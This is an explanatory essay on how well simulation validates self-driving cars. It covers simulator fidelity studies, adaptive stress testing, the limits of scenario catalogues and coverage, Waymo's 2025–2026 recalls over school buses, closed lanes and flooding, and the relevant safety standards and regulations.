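*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) compared simple simulators with detailed ones by testing Autoware Mini, a small version of the Autoware driving system, and a motion planner called FrenetiX. The simple and detailed simulators produced the same pass or fail result in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of these scenarios passed in both, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both. Among scenarios that failed in at least one simulator, only about 7% failed in both for Autoware Mini and 4% for FrenetiX.

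It is unclear which kind of disagreement was more common. According to the paper's main text, the simple simulators mostly missed failures, but the percentages in a footnote imply that they mostly produced false alarms. The footnote also seems to swap the two driving systems.

Because real failures are rare, a simulator can agree with the road in most scenarios even when most of the failures it reports are false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scenarios are real failures, and a simulator reproduces all of them but also produces false alarms in 2% of the others. It is right in about 98% of scenarios, yet only 100 of the 298 failures it reports are real. An adversarial search can lower that share further, because it looks for failures regardless of whether the car or the simulator causes them.

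### Adapting failures from a cheap simulator

Detailed simulators are slow, so it makes sense to look for failures in a cheap one first. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, then adapt those failures to the detailed simulator with the backward algorithm. Salimans and Chen developed this algorithm to train a program on a difficult video game from a single demonstration. Here, the demonstration is a collision that AST found in the cheap simulator:

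1. Replay the disturbances from that collision in the detailed simulator, and save the state at every step.
2. Start a simulation ten steps before the end, and train a neural network to choose disturbances that cause a collision from there.
3. Once it causes a collision, start four steps earlier and train again.
4. If it causes none within a set number of training rounds, start earlier anyway. After five unsuccessful starting points in a row, reject the original collision as a false alarm.
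5. Otherwise, continue until training reaches the start of the run.

Near the end of the run, the pedestrian is already almost in front of the car, so the network needs little luck to cause a collision. Each time the starting point moves earlier, the network has to learn only the few added steps. It can also depart from the demonstration, so it may find a collision even if the original disturbances no longer cause one.

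Koren and colleagues tested this on the crosswalk scenario with four artificial differences between the simulators. The table shows how many simulation steps each method needed to find a failure, with percentages of the steps that AST needed when it ran only in the detailed simulator:

| Simplification in the cheap simulator | AST, detailed simulator only | Backward algorithm, new network | Backward algorithm, network trained in cheap simulator | Extra steps in cheap simulator |
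|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steps of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 44,800 | 19,760 (44%) | 15,230 (34%) | 25,600 |
| Values rounded to one decimal | 46,800 | 13,320 (28%) | 2,840 (6%) | 57,200 |
| No tracker | 44,800 | 18,600 (42%) | 2,750 (6%) | 112,000 |
| No lidar-based perception | 135,000 | 6,330 (5%) | Not possible | 100,000 |

The percentages leave out the steps run in the simple simulator, so the time saved depends on how fast those steps are. Without the tracker, the method replaced about 42,000 detailed steps with 112,000 simple ones, which saves time only if a simple step takes less than about 38% as long as a detailed one. The simple simulators in *SimFusion* ran a test only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones. At 1.8 times the speed, the method would have added more time than it saved.

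The saving is probably much larger with an industrial simulator. In Nvidia's DriveSim, the backward algorithm took 4,060 steps and 10 hours to find a failure, or almost 9 seconds per step. Koren and colleagues give no result for AST alone in DriveSim, but 44,800 steps at that speed would take more than four and a half days. The system under test was still the simple driving rule from the crosswalk scenario, so the result does not show how well the method works on a commercial planner.

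In several other cases, a network already trained in the less detailed simulator found no failure in the detailed one, although a new network did. Koren and colleagues suspect that the trained network had stopped exploring because its choices had become nearly fixed. They recommend trying the trained network first and starting again with a new one if it finds nothing. With lidar-based perception, the two simulators required different disturbances, so the trained network could not be used in the detailed one.

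The method can also miss failures that have no close equivalent in the low-fidelity simulator. Koren and colleagues accept this when the aim is to find a likely failure, but warn that it could lead to a serious underestimate of the failure rate.

*SimFusion*, another method that combines simulators, predicts from a scenario's parameters whether a simple and a detailed simulator will agree, and uses the detailed one when they probably won't. In the same computing time, it found 2.1 times as many failures as a search in the detailed simulator alone. But when Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator, 20% of the Autoware Mini scenarios with a crossing pedestrian and 16% of the FrenetiX scenarios failed in the detailed one. Both methods assume that the detailed simulator is correct, which only tests with a real car can confirm.

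### Simulation against a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulation with track tests of a full-size self-driving car. They built a digital copy of part of the GoMentum test track in California and simulated a right turn at an intersection where a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she hesitated. They then grouped the simulated results and reproduced representative cases on the track, using a dummy as the pedestrian.

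On the track, 62.5% of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and the car hit the dummy in one of them. On the same track, 93.3% of the cases that were safe in simulation were also safe. The smallest counts that fit these percentages are 5 of 8 and 14 of 15. If the count was 5 of 8, the true share of unsafe cases that carry over could be from 24% to 91%.

Of the cases that passed in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track, but 6.7% were unsafe. If the same percentages applied to 10,000 scenarios, of which 100 were unsafe in simulation, about 63 of those 100 would be unsafe on the track, but so would about 660 of the 9,900 that passed. The track cases were not a random sample, so this is not an estimate for other tests, but it shows why testers should also run some of the scenarios that passed in simulation on the track.

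### Scoring the realism of traffic

A track test with a dummy reveals little about how real drivers react, so researchers compare simulated traffic with recordings of real traffic. Chang and colleagues found no standard measures for closed-loop traffic and used displacement error from the recorded path, collision rate and smoothness. Other scores compare statistics such as the distributions of speed and acceleration.

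Displacement error can give realistic and unrealistic behaviour the same score. Suppose half of all drivers at a merge stop to yield, and the other half drive on and end up 10 metres farther ahead. A simulated driver that yields at random half the time behaves like real drivers, but it matches the recording only half the time, so its average error is 5 metres. One that always stops halfway, at 5 metres, behaves like neither group but has the same average error.

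Comparing distributions avoids this problem, but rare events barely affect the result. If real drivers brake very hard in 1 of every 10,000 moments and simulated drivers never do, the two distributions can overlap by 99.99%. If simulated drivers brake that hard ten times too often, the overlap can be 99.91%. Despite these high scores, a stress test that depends on hard braking would find no failures in the first simulator and could overestimate their rate tenfold in the second.

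A more useful score would cover only the situations that the stress test uses, such as drivers' responses to a sudden cut-in. But if a response occurs once in 10,000 encounters, a dataset of 50,000 encounters would contain only about five examples of it. A search also puts the self-driving car in positions that no recording contains, so there may be no real response to compare with the simulated one.

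### What testers can check

Testers can check a simulator by replaying logged incidents with the software the car was running at the time. A simulation of the Cruise car's collision with the bus in San Francisco, for example, should produce the same wrong forecast and late braking. If it doesn't, the simulator is missing a known failure. Replaying uneventful drives is useful too, because a simulator that turns them into collisions produces false alarms.

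Testers can also try to reproduce a random sample of the simulated failures on a test track. If all 20 failures in a sample recur, they can be 95% confident that at least 86% of the simulated failures would recur there. Sampling passes is much less helpful, because even if all 20 are safe on the track, up to 14% of the rest could still be failures at the same confidence level. Track tests can therefore expose frequent false alarms much more easily than rare hidden failures.

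Some failures are hard to reproduce physically. Fremont and colleagues had their pedestrian walk in a straight line at 1 m/s to make the track tests easier. A failure found by adaptive stress testing (AST) may require a different pedestrian acceleration and sensor error every tenth of a second. A tester would have to simplify the pedestrian's movement and add the sensor errors in software, then check in simulation that the simplified version still causes the failure.

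Testers can state the range over which they validated the simulator. If they compared its braking with a real car's only on dry roads at up to 50 km/h, a simulated failure at 90 km/h in the rain is a reason to investigate, but not yet evidence about the car. The range has to be specific. For example, the simulated model car's turning radius was 14% too small to the right but 45% too small to the left, and Lambertenghi and colleagues suspect that its developers had calibrated it on right turns.

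The validation also has to match the tester's claim. Realistic camera images, for example, do not support a claim about stopping distance. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality and found that 94% reported some validation or measurement. But only 61 studies used measures from more than one of four areas: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

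## What a set of passed scenarios cannot show

A developer with an accurate simulator still has to decide what to run in it. The usual approach for self-driving cars is scenario-based validation, in which the developer lists the situations the car should handle, tests it in many versions of each, and presents the passes as evidence that the car is safe. Each pass covers only one concrete scenario, so the developer also has to argue that the results apply to untested situations.

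### From a catalogue to a safety claim

The method has five steps:

1. **Describe the operational design domain.** These are the roads, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends the system to drive. For a robotaxi, they might be city streets with speed limits up to 45 mph, by day and night, without snow.
2. **Build a catalogue.** The developer collects logical scenarios that can occur in this domain, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Recorded traffic, crash reports and experts all supply candidates.
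3. **Vary the parameters.** Software picks values for speeds, distances and timing, and runs the resulting concrete scenarios.
4. **Apply pass criteria.** A run might pass if the car hits nothing, keeps a minimum gap and reaches its destination.
5. **Argue coverage.** The developer argues that the tested scenarios represent the whole domain well enough.

The third step can't be exhaustive. A logical scenario with ten parameters and ten values for each contains $10^{10}$ concrete scenarios, which would take about 317 years to run at one second each. A thousand computers would reduce that to 116 days, but three more parameters would raise it to 317 years again. Testing only ten values per parameter can also miss failures. For example, testing speeds from 0 to 18 m/s in steps of 2 m/s would miss a failure that occurs only between 12.5 and 13.5 m/s.

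Engineers can measure how many combinations of parameter values their tests cover. Ten parameters with ten values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 100 combinations of values, for a total of 4,500. Each run covers 45 of these, and fewer than 200 well-chosen runs can cover them all, so the developer can truthfully report 100% pairwise coverage. But there are also 120,000 combinations of three values, and 200 runs cover at most 24,000 of them, or 20%. Apollo's failure at the stop sign needed three conditions at once: an unfinished lane change, a new route and a car whose front had already crossed the line.

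Coverage measures count only the parameters the developer has listed. Within that list, they are good at exposing gaps in a test plan, such as the lack of a run that combines rain with a cyclist.

### Disturbances missing from the test

A search can vary only what the tester lets it vary. Three recalls by Waymo in 2026 illustrate this and other limits, although the public accounts don't show whether Waymo's simulations missed the faults or Waymo never tested for them.

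One recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a weak source but one that draws on Waymo's filing, gives the most detailed account. The robotaxi stopped when an officer signalled it to. Cross traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the robotaxi moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. A shorter Reuters report, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026), confirms that the car lost sight of the officer after following directions. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

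Miss distance would have worked well here, because the run ended in a collision. But the test would have needed to include an officer and traffic that hid the officer at the wrong moment. A car could pass all 1,000 combinations in a catalogue of ten officer positions, ten gestures and ten kinds of lighting, and still fail to retain the signal as soon as a truck drove between it and the officer.

Rarity would be a weak excuse for leaving emergency scenes out of a set of test scenarios. In a letter about automated vehicles and first responders, NHTSA refused to call these scenes "edge cases" and described the inability to respond to them as a functional insufficiency.

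Learned components make omissions harder to notice. Koopman and Wagner (2016) point out in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that the training data serve as the actual requirements of such a component. Nobody can check millions of recorded scenes line by line, as an engineer can check the specification of ordinary software, and notice that none of them includes, for example, a police officer.

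Koopman and Wagner recommend that some tests feed the software abnormal data, such as infinite numbers, outdated measurements and clocks that jump backwards. They report that this commonly finds defects that extensive field testing missed, including basic design faults, but they give no counts and are describing their own method. The approach takes little effort because the same abnormal values work on many kinds of software. However, corrupted data doesn't reproduce difficult traffic situations, such as an officer hidden by a truck.

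### Failures nobody defined

A search can include the right situation and still miss the failure if the failure event is defined wrongly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes two groups of freeway incidents. Its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes the May incidents to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

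A car that enters a closed lane can be far from other road users. Suppose a car in ordinary traffic passes a truck with 1.5 metres to spare, while a car in an empty closed lane is 200 metres from the nearest worker. A search that uses miss distance would rate the second run as much farther from failure and move away from scenarios with closed lanes. A planner designed to keep its distance from other vehicles could even favour the closed lane.

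The right failure event is easy to write once someone has thought of it. If $b(t)$ is the distance from the car's outline to the edge of the closed area, counted as negative when any part of the car is inside,

$$d=\min_t b(t).$$

A car that stays 0.4 metres outside the cones scores 0.4, and one that drives 3 metres into the closed area scores −3. This score can guide the search towards gaps between cones. It doesn't mean that Waymo overlooked construction zones. A tester could define this failure perfectly and still miss it because the simulated cones were too easy to recognise.

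The recall for flooded roads involves a different kind of mistake. On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. This happened in San Antonio during extreme weather, and nobody was hurt, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo states that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. A test that checked only whether the car detected the water and slowed down would have recorded a pass. A collision test probably would have too, because there was no other road user to hit. The danger was loss of control, which a simulator can show only if it models how deep water affects a car.

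As a first remedy, Waymo shrank the operational design domain. On the day of the incident, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. The restriction covered 3,791 vehicles, and in May Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy. A smaller domain needs fewer passed scenarios, but the safety argument then also depends on recognising the excluded conditions before the car reaches them.

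Testers can reasonably reply that they don't need to foresee every failure, because broad requirements, such as obeying traffic law and staying on a passable surface, also cover situations that nobody had in mind. These requirements would cover both flooded roads and closed lanes. But they also produce more false alarms, since a car sometimes has to cross a lane line, for example, and someone has to turn "passable" into a test the simulator can apply.

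### When the search finds nothing

Finding no failures is weak evidence of safety if the search would have missed them. Random sampling found no collisions with the commercial truck planner, while AST found them in most of its runs, but only with a suitable learning rate. If testers had stopped after the random runs or tuned AST badly, the same planner would have looked much safer.

Testers can check how well a search finds faults by planting known ones in a copy of the planner. If the search finds 15 of 20 planted faults, a clean result on the real planner is stronger evidence than if it had found only two. But this evidence applies only to faults like the planted ones, and engineers tend to plant faults they can imagine.

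Two different searches can also give a rough estimate of what both have missed. Suppose one finds 20 distinct faults, the other finds 15, and 10 appear in both lists. The second search therefore found half of the first search's faults. If it found half of all faults, there are

$$\frac{20\times15}{10}=30$$

faults in total. The two searches found 25 between them, so about five remain. This assumes that finding a fault with one search makes it no more or less likely that the other finds it. In practice both tend to find the easy faults, which makes the estimate too low. If neither search can hide a police officer behind a truck, failures of that kind don't enter the estimate at all.

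### Scenarios the developers already know

A pass in a scenario that guided a repair shows only that the repair worked there.

Waymo's cars kept entering closed freeway lanes after several corrections. The dates up to June come from Waymo's filing with NHTSA, and the count of autumn incidents comes from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
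|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into construction zones in Phoenix |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved the response to closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area, and Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and freeway driving resumes from 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | Eleven further incidents in closed lanes |
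| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone near Burlingame "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to a California Department of Motor Vehicles statement quoted in ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo's second recall for closed lanes covered 4,488 vehicles and still had no permanent remedy in late November.

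One explanation is that each repair addressed only the incidents already seen. The cars in Phoenix missed signs at closed ramps, while those in the Bay Area drove between cones, so a fix for the first problem needn't solve the second. The June update may also have reduced the problem without eliminating it. There were 13 entries in 38 days in spring and 11 incidents in 40 days in autumn, but the rates can't be compared without knowing how many freeway miles the cars drove in each period. The two counts may also define an incident differently.

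The standard way to check for overfitting to the test scenarios is to hold some back, as researchers did when they retrained planners on generated crashes. Suppose a car passes all 800 scenarios that its developers worked with but only 180 of 200 held-out ones. The 90% pass rate is a better estimate of how the car would do on new scenarios from the same catalogue than the 100% rate. Held-out scenarios still can't show how the car would handle kinds of scenario that are missing from the catalogue.

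A held-out set also becomes less reliable each time developers reuse it, even if they learn only whether the software passed. If five versions of a planner each fail in 1% of scenarios, each version has a 37% chance of passing 100 held-out scenarios. If the versions fail in different scenarios, the chance that at least one passes all 100 is 90%. A developer who releases that version and reports only its result has selected a version that passed by luck. To avoid this, an outside body could keep the scenarios and record every attempt.

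### A new release is a different system

A passed scenario is evidence about the version of the software that was tested. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes how a software release dated 20 August 2025 led its cars to pass stopped school buses. The cars already had features that kept them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

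Both parts could have worked correctly when tested alone. The features for priority vehicles had been in earlier releases without causing this behaviour, and the new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average. An open-loop test of the predictor could therefore have shown an improvement. A closed-loop test with a stopped school bus could have exposed the fault if it ran until the bus switched off its lights, but a test that ended once the car had stopped would have recorded a pass.

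Simulation is much faster than road testing, so a developer can rerun a whole catalogue of scenarios for every release. Waymo knows of 12 citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. NHTSA put the fleet's pace at about 2 million miles a week, which works out to roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a 100,000-mile road test would have had only about an 8% chance of producing one. The behaviour was probably more common than the citations, but a simulation could have included a school bus in its first run.

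Waymo deployed the repair between 5 and 17 November 2025, after "successful validation", according to the filing. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had worked. NHTSA states in *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses* that most of the incidents reported during its investigation happened after the repair was complete. The NTSB is also investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

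Whatever validation Waymo used did not prevent further incidents. But the later incidents may have other causes, the filing doesn't say whether the validation used simulation, and publicity may have led schools to report more cases. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no citations since March 2026. That would fit a later improvement in the software, though citations also depend on someone seeing the violation.

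### What standards and regulations require

None of the main standards and regulations treats a list of passed simulations as sufficient proof of safety. They differ in what else they require and in whether they are binding:

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Role of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 34502 | Voluntary standard, published in 2022 | A central test method, with guidance on checking the simulator |
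| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard, published in 2022 | One of several methods for finding and evaluating hazards |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, first published in 2020 | Evidence within a wider safety case, if the developer justifies relying on it |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding for EU approval of fully automated vehicles | Evidence for approval, if the manufacturer shows that the simulation tools are credible |
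| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Not yet in force | Evidence alongside physical tests and audits, subject to a similar credibility check |

ISO 34502 comes closest to the five steps above. It describes how to derive critical scenarios from problems with perception, surrounding traffic and vehicle control, and how to test whether the system avoids unreasonable risk in them. It applies to limited-access highways, so a developer of a city robotaxi can use the method but can't claim that the standard covers all of the car's driving.

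ISO 21448 addresses hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the design or its performance is inadequate, the functional insufficiencies mentioned in NHTSA's letter. The standard classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Passing a known scenario can show that it is no longer hazardous. The developer also has to search for unknown hazardous scenarios, argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep monitoring after release. The standard therefore allows for an incomplete catalogue, but developers can't use it to work out how many unknown hazards remain.

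UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each claim. It doesn't prescribe a set of scenarios or a pass mark. If a developer claims that the car stops for school buses and cites simulations, the safety case also has to support the claim that the simulated buses and the car's response are realistic enough. Stating these claims makes missing evidence easier to see, but the outcome of the assessment depends heavily on how critical the assessor is.

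The EU regulation combines a minimum set of traffic scenarios with an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, physical tests and reporting once the vehicles are in service. Manufacturers must add any scenarios that their operational design domain requires. To use simulation, they must document how they validated their tools and the limits within which the results apply. The turning radius of the simulated model car illustrated one such limit.

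The regulation also mentions one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative target. Showing with 95% confidence that a car meets this target would take 30 million hours of representative driving without a death, by the rule of three from the earlier section on failure rates. That is 750 million miles at 25 mph. A few thousand passed scenarios can't show that the car meets the target unless the developer knows how often each scenario occurs and how likely the car is to fail in it.

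The UN regulation similarly combines a safety case, an audit of safety management, physical tests and monitoring in service. The UN working party responsible for automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026, and its parent body, WP.29, was due to vote on it in June. New regulations under the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement take effect at least six months after the UN notifies the participating countries, so this one would not take effect before 2027 even if WP.29 approved it in June.

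Under US federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can act when it finds a defect. California also requires a permit for driverless operation. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it can return to the state's freeways. Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, which could produce evidence that doesn't depend on a simulator.

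### What the road record adds

Road data include disturbances that nobody thought to simulate, in their real proportions. They are also the best answer to the criticism that scenario tests are artificial, because developers can use them to check simulated results against what happens on the road.

The best-known figures come from Waymo itself, which claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, 2026). Some independent support comes from analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI, which agreed that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025). The Los Angeles Times did its own analysis of federal data and reported in November 2026 that Waymo's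 crash rate per million miles was falling (*California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*).

The Los Angeles Times reported that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles had tripled in the previous year as the fleet grew. The accident rate per mile could still have fallen. It would have fallen by a quarter if mileage had quadrupled, for example. But a lower rate would show only that Waymo's cars have fewer accidents per mile than before. Comparing them with human drivers requires data on people driving similar roads at similar times, and an allowance for minor crashes that people never report.

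These results are much stronger evidence about injuries than about deaths. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, according to NHTSA figures cited by NPR. At the rates Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about 77 reported injuries over that distance but only one death. That is enough data to show a large reduction in injuries, but it would mean little if the cars had caused no deaths. At 2 million miles a week, the fleet would have needed until about March 2027 to reach the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The fleet has grown since, so it may get there sooner, but the miles come from many software releases.

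Average rates also don't show the conditions in which the miles were driven. Waymo began offering freeway rides only in 2025, so a total that includes years of city driving is weak evidence about freeways. Failures can cluster, because every car runs the same software. Seven cars entered closed lanes on a single day in May, and treating them as seven independent events would overstate how much we can infer about other days and roads.

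Crash records, like miss distance, can fail to reveal driving faults that don't lead to a collision. Waymo reported no collisions from the eleven closed-lane incidents in autumn, and none from the school-bus fault covered by its 2025 recall, so a fleet with these faults could still have an excellent crash rate. The school-bus fault came to public attention through the Austin school district, which documented 19 illegal passes, including one while a student was still in the road.

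Developers can turn such incidents into new scenarios for the catalogue. This is probably the best way to combine the two kinds of evidence, because driving on real roads exposes situations that nobody imagined, and developers can then simulate thousands of variations on them before the next release. But the first incident of each kind still puts passengers and other road users at risk.
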